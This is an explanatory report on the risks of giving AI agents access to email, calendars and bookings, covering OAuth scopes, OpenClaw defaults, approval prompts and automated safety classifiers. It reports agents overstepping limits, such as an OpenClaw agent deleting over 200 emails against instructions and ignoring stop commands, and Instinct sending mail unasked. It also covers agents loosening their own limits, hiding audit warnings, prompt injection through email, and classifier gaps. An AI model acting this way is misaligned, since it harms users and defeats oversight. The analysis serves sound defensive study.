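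The two forum posts show that a technical choice inside a connector can determine what access a customer gives away, though they don't show how common the problem is. The vendor can easily avoid this, whereas Dana would have to read developer documentation to notice it. When a vendor requests more access than its product needs, it is hard to justify making her bear the resulting loss because she clicked "Allow".

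No choice of scopes would have prevented the Wednesday booking, because an agent with only the minimum scopes can still misread a date. Narrow scopes limit the damage a mistake or an attacker can do. They work best against actions Dana would never have authorised, such as emptying her mailbox.

### Browser sessions, passwords and API keys

The restaurant booking involves none of these scopes. If the booking site doesn't let customers grant access through OAuth, the agent can use a browser where Dana is already logged in to the site. The browser holds a session cookie, a small piece of data that the site uses to check that she has signed in. An agent that controls the browser can do almost anything she can do on the site, including cancelling other reservations, reading her booking history and charging her saved card, and the site usually can't distinguish the agent's clicks from hers.

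She could also give the agent her password. Instinct's policy describes users giving the assistant usernames and passwords to sign in to their accounts, and payment details to book rides. A password can't be limited to certain actions, and it works until Dana changes it, which may lock out her phone and her husband as well as the agent. If she has used it for other accounts, whoever steals it from the agent may get into those too.

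An API key is a little better, because Dana can usually cancel it without changing her password. Some services let the holder restrict what a key can do, but a broad key may give the agent full access to the account. Older mail protocols can also give an agent more access than it needs. Google's *Restricted Scopes* requires the full mail.google.com scope for any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP, the protocols that many mail programs use. A hobbyist who connects an agent to Gmail this way lets it permanently delete mail, even if it only needs to read it.

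*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines a delegation right as an account holder's authority to let an automated proxy use privileges the holder already has. The authority must be revocable and limited in scope, and the agent must act as the user's representative without becoming a new account owner. An OAuth grant for Gmail fits this definition fairly well, although its scopes are coarse. A shared password fits it badly, because it gives the agent every privilege Dana has and she can only revoke that access by changing the password she uses herself.

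Without help from the booking site, the configurer has to set limits elsewhere. Dana could run the agent in a separate browser profile logged in only to the booking site. She could also replace her usual card with a prepaid one holding 100 euros, enough for one 80-euro deposit but not an accidental second. The vendor could require an approval prompt before any payment. None of these measures would let the site distinguish the agent's bookings from Dana's.

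### A separate mailbox and calendar for the agent

Dana could give the agent its own accounts instead of access to hers. OpenClaw recommends dedicated accounts for an agent that a team shares, and some companies now sell them. Nylas, for example, offers an "Agent Account" with a mailbox and calendar that a developer controls through software. The agent sends invitations from its own address, and they appear as normal invitations in Google, Microsoft and Apple calendars. It can also accept or decline invitations.

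Dana would forward Omar's email to this address, or copy the agent into the conversation. The agent would see that exchange and nothing else in her mailbox. It could check her availability on a calendar she shares with it, ideally one showing only free and busy times. If something went wrong, she could close the agent's account without touching her own. Omar would see that the reply did not come from Dana's address, which would make it easier for him to ask whether a person wrote it.

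This takes more effort than clicking "Allow". The Nylas version requires an API key and a registered domain, which means using either a trial address from Nylas or Dana's own domain with the right mail settings. Dana also has another account to secure, and another company holds her correspondence. She must remember to forward messages, so she loses part of the benefit of an assistant that watches her inbox. Omar may not trust an unfamiliar address, and may think it rude that a consultant has delegated her reply to him.

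The agent would still need a card or booking login to pay the deposit. A separate mailbox therefore limits what the agent can read and whose name it uses, but not what it can spend. The arrangement suits a company that wants a scheduling address for customers better than it suits a consultant with a few important clients.

### Reviews and administrator controls

Google reviews apps more strictly the more data they can reach. Apps need only basic verification for scopes Google calls non-sensitive, and more for sensitive ones such as gmail.send. They need the strictest verification for "restricted" scopes, which include gmail.compose and most scopes that can read a mailbox. An app that stores restricted data on servers or transmits it must also pass a security assessment. A hosted agent that reads Gmail will normally need this assessment because the mail passes through the vendor's servers.

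Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires developers to declare all the scopes their app uses and to use the data only as they have told users they will. An app that only sends occasional emails should not request full access to the mailbox. But the way scopes are classified weakens vendors' incentive to request less access. According to Nylas' *Gmail API OAuth scopes reference*, gmail.compose triggers the same outside assessment as gmail.readonly and gmail.modify, so a vendor that needs to create drafts does not avoid the assessment by leaving out permission to read the inbox. Unless Google's reviewers object, the vendor can request gmail.modify at little extra cost and leave room for later features.

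These reviews can catch an app that asks for too much access or stores mail carelessly, but they do not establish that the model will choose the right evening. They also cover self-hosted agents less well. Google generally doesn't require verification for apps that developers build for personal use, so someone who registers a private connection for OpenClaw may see only a warning screen. In that case, only the configurer decides whether the scopes make sense.

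In organisations, administrators have more control. Under Microsoft's system, employees can consent to delegated Mail.Read or Mail.Send themselves by default, but the organisation can restrict this. Application permissions work without a signed-in user and can cover every mailbox in the organisation, so they always require an administrator's consent. The administrator can then limit the app to chosen mailboxes, for example by giving a scheduling agent access to the reception desk's mailbox but not the finance director's. A private customer has no administrator and usually no comparable setting.

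Zhang and Xu examine who should decide whether an account holder can use an agent. In their economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain over the gains. The user sets up workflows, the provider adapts its agent to the platform, and the platform invests in security. If the platform can refuse all agents at will, the user and the provider invest too little because they fear losing access later. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, the provider invests too little in safety because other people bear some of the harm.

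Zhang and Xu favour certification. A platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards for explicit authorisation, revocation, record-keeping and limited data use, among other things, but it could still refuse agents that fell short. Google's review of restricted scopes is similar in some ways, but Google both sets the standard and decides who passes. Zhang and Xu support their case with a theoretical model and simulations that use assumed values. They did not test it on actual users, and they do not offer the simulations as estimates of any particular dispute.

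The account host also controls the account itself, which worries some users more than any single permission. Collins (2026) reports in *‘I'm not risking my Gmail account’* that some Gemini users fear losing 20 years of Gmail over one AI mistake. Google rewrote its terms of service in response to outrage over bans linked to Antigravity, its AI coding tool. Narrow scopes do not protect users if the host suspends the whole account, but a separate account for the agent may limit the loss.

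### The Model Context Protocol

Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to a model. A Gmail connector built this way is an MCP server, which receives tool calls from the agent framework and sends the corresponding requests to Google. Dana may therefore give two separate permissions, one for her agent to use the connector and another for the connector to use her Gmail account.

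The protocol's rules cover the grant between the agent and the connector. In the November 2025 version of the specification, authorisation is optional. Connectors that support it over the web should follow rules based on OAuth. The agent's software must state which connector it wants a token for, and the connector must reject tokens issued for any other connector and must not pass the agent's token on to another service such as Gmail. These rules make it harder for a malicious connector to reuse a token elsewhere. Connectors that run on the user's machine normally take their credentials from that machine.

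A connector can follow every rule in MCP and still hold a Google token with the full mail.google.com scope, so Dana has to check which permissions Google's consent screen lists, even if the connector's maker advertises support for MCP authorisation. The maker can offer separate tools for reading and sending email, and request only the Google permissions those tools need.

### Disconnection and the Instinct case

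Revoking a token stops future access to the account, but it does not delete data the vendor has already copied. For example, in August 2026 Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, reported that the assistant Instinct had summarised her emails three hours after she disconnected it from her Google account.

According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675*, Vo said the Gmail connector was off and Instinct had kept copies of her mail to search later. The last stored email dated from before the disconnection, and nobody confirmed that Instinct still had access to her account. As far as the evidence shows, revoking access worked, but Google could do nothing about mail already on Instinct's servers.

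Instinct's privacy policy treats revoking access and deleting data as separate steps. The company revised the policy on 26 August, five days after the date the database gives for the incident. Users can revoke access by asking the agent or by disconnecting in the settings. They can also request deletion of the data collected from Google, but the only way the policy describes for deleting it themselves is to delete their Instinct account. A user who wants to keep the assistant without Gmail therefore has to ask the company to remove the old mail. The policy rules out training AI models on data received from Google Workspace, but users have no direct way to check this.

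In a related complaint, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, said Instinct had sent a harmless email from her account without checking with her first. Under that complaint, the AI Incident Database's *Instinct* reports that Spear Street Technology acknowledged its early users' security concerns and had changed the product to block certain actions. The company's recorded reply does not mention retained mail.

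Vendors have a legitimate reason to keep an index, since searching a stored copy is faster than fetching thousands of messages for every question. But a person who clicks "Disconnect" probably expects the assistant to stop using her mail. Only the vendor can make the button do that, or at least offer to delete the stored copies at the same time. With a self-hosted agent, Dana can delete the index from her own disk, but the model developer may keep any messages the agent sent to a hosted model for as long as its retention rules allow.

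## Default settings and who can change them

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has chosen another. Docker's *Permissions* describes agent software that first checks rules that block a tool, then rules that allow one, and uses a "safety mode" to decide every tool call that no rule covers. Few people write a rule about accepting dinner invitations, so the safety mode would normally determine whether an agent may accept one.

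The vendor makes a safety decision when it chooses the default, even if the configurer can change the setting later. To change it before the first mistake, Dana has to know the setting exists, understand it and realise that it matters. The vendor's choice remains in effect for anyone who does not do all three.

### Who can reach an OpenClaw agent

OpenClaw's *Security*, as of 25 November 2026, describes the defaults as conservative. That is mostly accurate for access to the agent. If a stranger messages Dana's agent on WhatsApp, they receive a pairing code, and the agent ignores the message until Dana approves. According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, codes expire after an hour and each channel allows at most three pending requests. Dana can open the agent to everyone, but only by explicitly changing the setting.

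Pairing applies to chat messages, not to the contents of a mailbox. Omar can email Dana without a code, and the agent reads his invitation because its job includes reading her email. Text quoted in a chat also reaches the model without pairing. If Dana replies to a stranger's message in a group and asks the agent to deal with it, the model receives the stranger's words too, although the stranger could not have instructed the agent directly. She can filter quoted text by sender, but OpenClaw passes it on unfiltered by default. This default is practical, since a reply often makes little sense without the message it answers.

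The Gateway normally accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and even those need a credential. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes an exception for containers, which are packaged environments for running software. Inside a container, the Gateway also listens for connections from outside, but it won't start without authentication.

Listening only for local connections does not stop every attack from outside. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) describes a flaw in earlier versions that leaked the Gateway's token to an attacker if the owner clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then take over the installation.

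### What the agent can do by default

OpenClaw is much more permissive once the agent starts a task. By default, the agent can run commands on its host machine without an approval prompt. An April 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* calls this "now the default host behavior", which suggests that an earlier default was stricter. In May, OpenClaw called it "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself", and its September documentation used almost the same wording.

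The November page lists two exceptions to the conservative defaults: containers, and a few workspace chat services where the agent trusts all members. It also warns that agents can send messages across conversations and chat services, but does not mention unapproved commands. Yet OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, from October, confirms that an agent has full access if nobody has restricted it or set up a sandbox. According to documentation from 27 November, an agent can still have full access that nobody has explicitly selected, so this default remained even though OpenClaw had changed its description of the defaults.

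Unapproved commands also put the stored Gmail token at risk. A sandbox would reduce this risk if it kept the token out of the agent's reach, but sandboxing is optional, and without it the agent's tools run on the host. OpenClaw says the sandbox is imperfect but materially limits access to files and programs "when the model does something dumb".

OpenClaw now offers four permission modes for individual sessions. Read-only mode blocks commands. Guarded mode asks a person about any command outside an approved list, while workspace mode has a language model review such commands first. Full access has no reviewer. These modes cover files and commands, so their effect on Dana's dinner depends on how her agent sends email and makes bookings. If it sends email by running a program on the host, guarded mode can hold back the reply to Omar. But guarded mode alone does not make the agent ask before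 it clicks "Book" on a restaurant's website.

OpenClaw gives full access by default, but its *Permission modes* recommends a stricter setting, called auto, for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default". Auto is meant to allow useful access without asking a person about every unlisted command.

### Changes between May and November 2026

The table compares OpenClaw's documentation from May with pages from September to November.

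| Setting | Default in May | Default in autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from unknown senders | Agent ignores them until the owner approves a pairing code | Same on most channels; a few workspace channels trust all members |
| Connections to the Gateway | Local machine only | Same on ordinary machines; wider in containers, with authentication |
| Commands on the host | No approval | No approval |
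| Sandbox | Off | Off |
| Quoted text from outsiders | Reaches the model | Reaches the model |
| Direct messages from several people | Command-line setup gave each sender a separate session | Command-line setup leaves everyone in one shared session |
| New plugins | Built-in scan blocked those with critical findings | No built-in blocking scan; warning about unfamiliar sources |
| Settings changes by the agent | Agent could change a narrow set directly | Agent must request changes; full access approves permitted ones automatically |

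If Dana let her business partner message the agent, his messages would enter the same shared session as hers, so the agent might tell him something she had discussed with it privately. OpenClaw recommends separate sessions when several people use an agent, and its audit command suggests them when it detects this. Dana would have to read the advice or run the audit to learn about the recommendation.

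OpenClaw also loosened the rule on messages between chat services. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, an agent working in one service can now send messages through another without the configurer opting in. Upgraded installations adopt this default unless the configurer has explicitly set the option to false, so the Foundation can change how Dana's agent behaves when she installs an update. The Foundation handled the new permission modes more cautiously, since existing sessions without a mode keep their earlier settings, according to OpenClaw.

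### Settings that limit the agent itself

A limit gives little protection if the agent can remove it. An agent that misreads an instruction, or obeys one hidden in an email, could turn off approval prompts and then send a message the user would have refused. The new setting could also affect everything the agent does after that task. In April 2026, OpenClaw tightened its rules so that agents could change only a short list of settings, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026).

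By October, the tool an agent uses to inspect its settings could no longer change them. The agent must now send a request to a separate setup agent built into OpenClaw, which turns the request into one of a fixed set of operations. In a restricted session, a person must then approve the exact change with a button or a specific command, and replying "yes" in the chat does not count.

Full access is the default, however, and under it OpenClaw applies permitted changes automatically. An owner who has never opened the settings may therefore have an agent that can get its own limits changed without her approval. Setting `tools.openclaw.autoApproveChanges` to false makes human approval required even under full access.

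The switch alone would not protect Dana much, because an agent with unrestricted access to files and commands could probably edit the settings file directly. The setup agent at least checks that a change is valid and records it, so requiring approval there is most useful if she also restricts access to files and commands.

Anthropic protects one such setting in Claude Code, its coding agent, which also has an "auto" mode. Claude Code ignores any entry in a project's settings files that would turn this mode on. A coding agent normally works in the project folder, so this prevents an edited file there from turning the mode on.

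There is less reason to stop an agent from tightening its limits. Zheng and colleagues made an add-on for OpenClaw that automatically applies protective settings for people who would struggle to do it themselves. The owner still has to trust the add-on, because OpenClaw advises treating add-on folders as trusted code.

### The audit, the baselines and the dangerous flags

People who configure OpenClaw can run `openclaw security audit` to look for risky settings. According to OpenClaw's *Running the security audit*, the command checks, among other things, whether strangers can trigger the agent, whether the Gateway is exposed to a network and whether other accounts on the machine can read the agent's files. It also warns about unapproved commands, but OpenClaw says this warning does not prove a fault, since it chose the setting deliberately.

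If Dana adds `--fix`, the audit replaces open group access with a list of permitted groups and tightens file permissions. It does not turn on a sandbox or approval prompts, so her agent could still have full access afterward.

She can also hide findings she has decided to accept, but she cannot hide the audit's notice that suppressions are active. OpenClaw normally requires approval before an agent can add or remove suppressions through a command, unless commands already run without approval. Under the default settings, an agent could therefore hide warnings about its own configuration without asking anyone.

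OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* provides settings to copy for people who want a stricter starting point. The "hardened baseline" blocks commands, file tools and automation, keeps different senders' conversations apart and restricts the Gateway to the local machine. Dana would then turn on only the tools her mail and booking tasks need. The same page also offers a "secure baseline" that protects the Gateway and requires pairing but leaves commands as they were, so a hobbyist could easily copy the wrong one.

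Even the hardened baseline keeps the messaging tools, since an assistant that cannot send messages is of little use for this work, so the baseline would not stop the agent from telling Omar the wrong evening. OpenClaw also warns that text from other people can influence a request the owner makes, even if those people are not allowed to use the tools themselves.

OpenClaw marks some options as dangerous in their names, and the audit reports several risky options when someone turns them on. One of these, `hooks.gmail.allowUnsafeExternalContent`, removes the markings that identify incoming Gmail text to the model as external. OpenClaw advises using it only briefly, for narrow debugging. Someone who copies a block of settings from a guide is less likely to notice the warning in the name than someone who types it.

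### Suppliers that repackage OpenClaw

Many people get OpenClaw through another company, which may change its defaults. E2B's *Quick start*, a guide to running OpenClaw on E2B's cloud service, turns on an option that disabled the check on devices connecting to the control page. The option's name begins with "dangerously". The guide also sets the Gateway to accept connections from other machines. It keeps token authentication, but if the reader supplies no token, the example uses "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read in the guide.

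OpenClaw has since retired the device option, so current versions ignore it. This protects people who still follow the old instructions, even if E2B and its customers do nothing.

Other suppliers have made OpenClaw stricter. Kilo's KiloClaw product blocks all commands on the host by default until the configurer lists the permitted ones, according to its documentation, *Exec Approvals*. NemoClaw, a security layer from the chipmaker NVIDIA, restricts the files and outside services an agent can reach. Its default list of permitted services includes Telegram, GitHub and several model and software services, but no mailbox or booking site, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). An agent needs the operator's approval to reach an unlisted site.

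Two people who say they "use OpenClaw" may therefore have quite different protection, depending on which company supplied it.

### Hosted products and workplace administrators

The mainstream hosted assistants have more cautious defaults for email. In both Claude and Gemini Enterprise, a person normally approves an email before it is sent.

A hosted vendor can also tighten a default for everyone overnight, as the maker of Instinct did when it blocked certain actions after complaints. Users did not have to install an update or change anything. A vendor could loosen a default the same way, and a customer who had never looked at the setting might not notice.

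In workplaces, administrators can also control agents' access, but the default differs between products. Claude's workplace plans and Gemini Enterprise keep mail access off until an administrator turns it on, whereas Microsoft's platform lets employees decide unless the organisation has restricted this. An administrator who has never considered agents may therefore have blocked them in one product and allowed them in another.

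OpenClaw has a limited equivalent for teams that share a Gateway. Only an administrator can choose full access for a session. But if nobody chooses a mode, the session follows the general configuration, which also gives full access unless someone has restricted it.

Customers have little evidence for comparing how well such safeguards work. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 agents, found that most developers share little information about safety and evaluations. A customer can learn from a help page that an assistant asks before sending mail, but not how often it fails to ask.

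### Measurements of OpenClaw installations

Zheng and colleagues cite the security journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March 2026 that hundreds of OpenClaw administrative interfaces were open to the public internet. The interfaces leaked complete configuration files, including API keys and OAuth secrets. An attacker with the right credentials from such a file might be able to read the owner's mail without involving the agent.

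By default, an OpenClaw Gateway on an ordinary machine listens only locally, but this safe default did not protect the owners of hundreds of exposed interfaces. The exposures do not show that the default itself failed, since some owners may have changed the setting, used a container or followed a supplier's guide. They also do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows exactly how many people run OpenClaw.

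Shan and colleagues, cited by Zheng and colleagues, ran 47 attack scenarios against OpenClaw and found that its default protections stopped 17% of attacks on average. Attacks that escaped the sandbox or hid instructions in outside content were the hardest to stop. Because the scenarios were deliberately hostile, the figure does not measure how often an ordinary owner will suffer harm.

A study by Chen and colleagues, also cited there, is closer to everyday use. They examined step by step what OpenClaw did when it was still called Clawdbot, and rated 58.9% of its behaviour as safe overall, but none of it when the user's intention was ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues describe how an ambiguous email request can go wrong when a user asks the agent to organise old messages and it decides that many have expired and deletes them without asking. Newer models may well handle such requests better, but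 requiring confirmation before bulk deletion by default would help with any model.

### Strict or permissive defaults

The case for strict defaults is that the people who most need protection are the least likely to set it up. Zheng and colleagues note that students and office workers now use OpenClaw but often lack the expertise to recognise an attack or a bad configuration. An expert can quickly change a strict default she finds annoying, but a beginner with a permissive one may not learn that the setting exists until the agent has deleted her mail.

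Strict defaults also have drawbacks. People install an agent to get things done, so one that can't run a program or open a booking site may seem broken. If it asks about every small step, they may stop reading the prompts or turn them all off at once, which leaves them worse off than a moderate default would. E2B's guide suggests how this can happen even among professionals, since the company switched off a security check in its instructions for getting customers started.

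OpenClaw's choice made some sense for its first users, many of whom were programmers who ran the agent on their own machines and wanted it to act freely. It is harder to defend now that the software has a much wider audience. KiloClaw and NemoClaw show that a supplier can put stricter defaults on the same software, but not whether customers keep them.

Much of the conflict disappears if the default depends on the action. An agent can search Dana's mail, check her calendar and write a draft without interrupting her, because she can ignore the result if it is wrong. Sending a message to someone new, paying a deposit, deleting mail in bulk and loosening the agent's own limits are harder to undo, and most people do them far less often. A vendor could require approval for these by default without making the agent tiresome to use. OpenClaw's main controls instead divide actions by whether they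 involve files or commands on the host, which suits programming better than correspondence.

The default setting also affects who should be responsible for a loss. If the approval prompt was off by default, in a menu Dana had no reason to open, she is more like someone who was never offered a prompt than someone who switched it off, because the vendor made the decision. OpenClaw's licence doesn't make this distinction, so if the agent paid two deposits, Dana would have to recover the second from the restaurant or lose the money.

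## Asking the user before acting

If Dana's agent has approval prompts switched on, their value depends on what triggers them, what they show, whether she reads them and what makes the agent stop. In some products, the agent framework blocks certain actions until a person agrees. In others, the model only has instructions to ask first, and the framework carries out whatever the model requests.

### What happens when an agent asks

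When software enforces the pause, the agent framework holds each tool call the model produces and checks it against its rules before running it. If a rule requires approval, the framework asks the user and waits. It runs the call once the user agrees. If the user refuses, the framework reports this to the model, which usually continues with the task.

Claude Code's auto mode is an example of how a product can select which actions need attention. According to Anthropic's documentation, it first applies, with some exceptions, any rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular actions. Most actions that only read information then go ahead, as do ordinary edits in the working folder. Everything else goes to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to allow the action. Rules that deny an action block it in every mode, and rules that require a prompt still apply in auto mode.

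Many prompts don't show users enough about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found 31 that involved prompts displaying a command but not its effect on the files. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but anyone who approves it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Dana would face the same problem if a prompt read "Use Gmail?" without naming the recipient. A useful prompt would show the recipient's address and the full text of the reply. For the booking, it would show the restaurant, day, time, deposit and refund deadline. It could also show the line in Omar's email that mentions Thursday, so that she could compare it with the proposed action without opening her mailbox.

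Products also differ in how much a single click approves. OpenClaw ties approval of a command to the exact request and rejects later changes to it. If a booking tool worked the same way and someone else took the 7:30 table while Dana was deciding, the agent would have to ask again before booking one at 9:00. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a browser extension that lets a user allow one action or "always allow actions on this site". Dana might choose the second option so that the agent can look for a free table, without realizing that it also lets the agent change her other reservations.

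A refusal may cover less than the user intends. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This is useful when a tool is broken. But if Dana refuses to approve a reply accepting Omar's dinner invitation because she doesn't want to go, the agent might accept his calendar invitation instead. She needs to tell it that she has rejected the dinner and not just the wording of the reply.

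### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when she connected it to her larger, primary inbox, it began deleting messages without asking.

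Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots she posted, in which she orders the agent to stop by instant message and it carries on. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote on 23 February. TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200 emails. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised that it would not happen again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

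LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure came during "compaction". A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the framework replaces the older part with a summary. A large inbox uses up the space quickly. If the summary leaves out the instruction to wait, the model still has the task of clearing out mail, but without that condition. That would also explain why the agent behaved well for weeks, since a small test inbox might never have triggered compaction.

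A model can lose or misread an instruction given in conversation, or give more weight to other text. A rule in the software is outside the conversation, so the framework checks every deletion against it even if the model has lost the instruction. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action if the user has said something like "wait until I review", but Anthropic warns that the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove them. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

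Organisations can set similar rules for mail. Anthropic's workplace plans let account owners allow Claude to search and summarise email but not send it, and individual users cannot override the restriction. Yue wanted only suggestions, so she could have used an even simpler limit, a read-only access token. The account host would then have refused every deletion. The agent's promise afterwards was only text in a conversation, so it protected her no better than her original instruction had.

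Software rules can also fail if the software doesn't recognise the action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a program that uses a language model to sort tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, and then applies the user's rules. In a simulation where the user had forbidden a whole category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in it. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced this to 11%. A limit in the access token avoids this problem because the account host has already defined which operations the limit covers.

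### Requests that could mean several things

Unlike Yue's instruction, many requests to an agent are unclear. In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, which Zheng and colleagues cite under Chen's name, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw 34 tasks in six categories. They recorded everything it did, and an automated judge and human reviewers assessed each run.

| Category | Share of runs judged safe |
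|---|---|
| Invented facts and reliability | 100% |
| Safety in routine operations | 75% |
| Deceiving the user about what happened | 71% |
| Resistance to prompt injection and similar attacks | 57% |
| Unexpected results from ambitious goals | 50% |
| Misunderstood intentions and false assumptions | 0% |

In one test of ambiguity, a user rushing out the door asks the agent to delete the large files slowing down a folder and apply "the new default configuration" to the rest. Some of the large files might be disposable copies and others the only archive, and the user never says what the new configuration is. In every ambiguous case, the agent made assumptions and took drastic action, such as deleting files in bulk or overwriting settings, when it should have asked the user.

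The zero comes from only a few cases, since the six categories average fewer than six tasks each. Hu and colleagues also tested only one model, MiniMax M2.1. For tasks that needed a real account, such as Gmail, the agent wrote its intended action to a file instead of carrying it out. The audit is therefore weak evidence about how often today's agents misread requests, but it does show a problem with letting the model decide when to ask, because a model that treats a misread request as clear has no reason to stop and ask.

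Dana might ask her agent to "sort out dinner with Omar this week" when Omar has suggested both Wednesday and Thursday. A framework that always requires her approval before the agent pays a deposit would show her the chosen day, even if the model had not detected that there was a choice.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study from February 2026, in which Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests and 11% were to get approval before acting. Product settings can discourage such questions. For example, Claude Code's auto mode nudges the model to keep working without clarifying questions, although it still asks when the user's request depends on its asking.

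### Five ways to arrange approval

The table shows how five common designs would handle Dana's dinner, assuming the agent replies to Omar correctly but then tries to book Wednesday.

| Design | What Dana does | Does she have a chance to catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Approves the reply, then the booking | Yes, if the prompt shows the day |
| Draft for review | Reads the reply and sends it herself | No, because the draft correctly names Thursday |
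| Approval of a plan | Approves dinner on Thursday for four, with a deposit of up to 80 euros | Only if the plan already contains the error |
| Standing permission | Decides beforehand that the agent may book restaurants | No |
| Automatic classifier | Nothing, unless the classifier objects | Only if the classifier blocks the booking or asks her |

Drafts suit email well because people already know how to read and correct a message before sending it. A booking has no natural draft, but a framework can show the user a form that the agent has filled in. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers something close to this, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). It has two forms of approval, a simple confirmation and one that returns control to the user, who can change the details before the action runs. The second form would let Dana correct Wednesday to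 Thursday herself instead of refusing the booking and hoping the next attempt was right.

With plan approval, the user makes one decision about the whole task. In the older version of Claude in Chrome's side panel, the user approves a list of websites and an approach, and Claude then works within them. It still checks with the user before sensitive steps such as entering personal information. A plan shows Dana whether the agent has understood her, which separate prompts may not. But the agent can still make a mistake after she approves the plan. To catch it, the framework would have to compare the booking with the approved plan and stop if the day or the price had changed.

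Standing permission avoids interruptions, but Dana has to decide before she knows the details. If she lets the agent accept dinners with clients, it could accept an invitation from a client she is about to drop. She could limit the permission by price or person, or to bookings with free cancellation, but she would have to foresee the need for each condition.

A classifier doesn't require Dana to anticipate problems, but it can judge only what it receives. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the original classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools returned. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile text. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish a detail the agent found in a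 document from one it made up. An email classifier that worked the same way wouldn't receive Omar's invitation, so it would have no basis for rejecting Wednesday unless Dana had mentioned Thursday herself.

Vendors can also prohibit the agent from taking certain actions. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude in Chrome may not make purchases or permanently delete email in any permission mode, so Dana would have to pay the restaurant's deposit herself. The guide does not explain whether software enforces each ban or the model has learned to refuse, and Yue's case shows why the difference matters.

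### The move to automatic approval

In August 2026 Anthropic let Claude's Gmail connector send mail. 9to5Google noted that Claude could now send a reply the user had never seen, while Anthropic stressed that users control when Claude needs approval. By default, Claude asked first. In late October, Anthropic began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

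In Auto mode, Claude can send, reply to and forward mail without asking unless an automated check flags the action or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. Dana can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set individual tools to "Always ask". If she never chose a mode, a new session may now reply to Omar without showing her the message, although an older session would have stopped to ask her first.

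Anthropic justifies the change by pointing to how badly people review prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that a person had approved, and in only six did it allow one that a person had refused.

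Anthropic also graded real Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures are less conclusive because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work.

The classifier looks weaker on the mistakes that matter most to Dana. Anthropic earlier tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than its user wanted, and it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. When one user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the PR's history. An email classifier could make the same mistake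 with "deal with Omar". Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, partly in response to attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company. Anthropic advises people to stay close or consider manual approval when Claude in Chrome handles money or sends messages in their name.

All these figures measure dangerous actions in coding. They don't show how often Claude asks before it sends an email or how often its check would stop a mistaken booking. Email mistakes can also be harder to detect than a command that wipes a database, because a polite reply that accepts the wrong evening looks like any other. A classifier that blocks 89% of dangerous commands could therefore miss most errors of this kind.

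### How people respond to prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's earlier post. This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because an attentive person would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless. The tester study is better evidence of carelessness because the researchers knew which prompt was dangerous. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that attention declines. However, they were not working on their own projects and might have taken more care with their own files.

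Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also said they became less careful in their own work over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A vendor would therefore be wrong to treat repeated approval as a wish for automation. If Dana has approved thirty replies, she may trust the agent or she may have stopped reading them.

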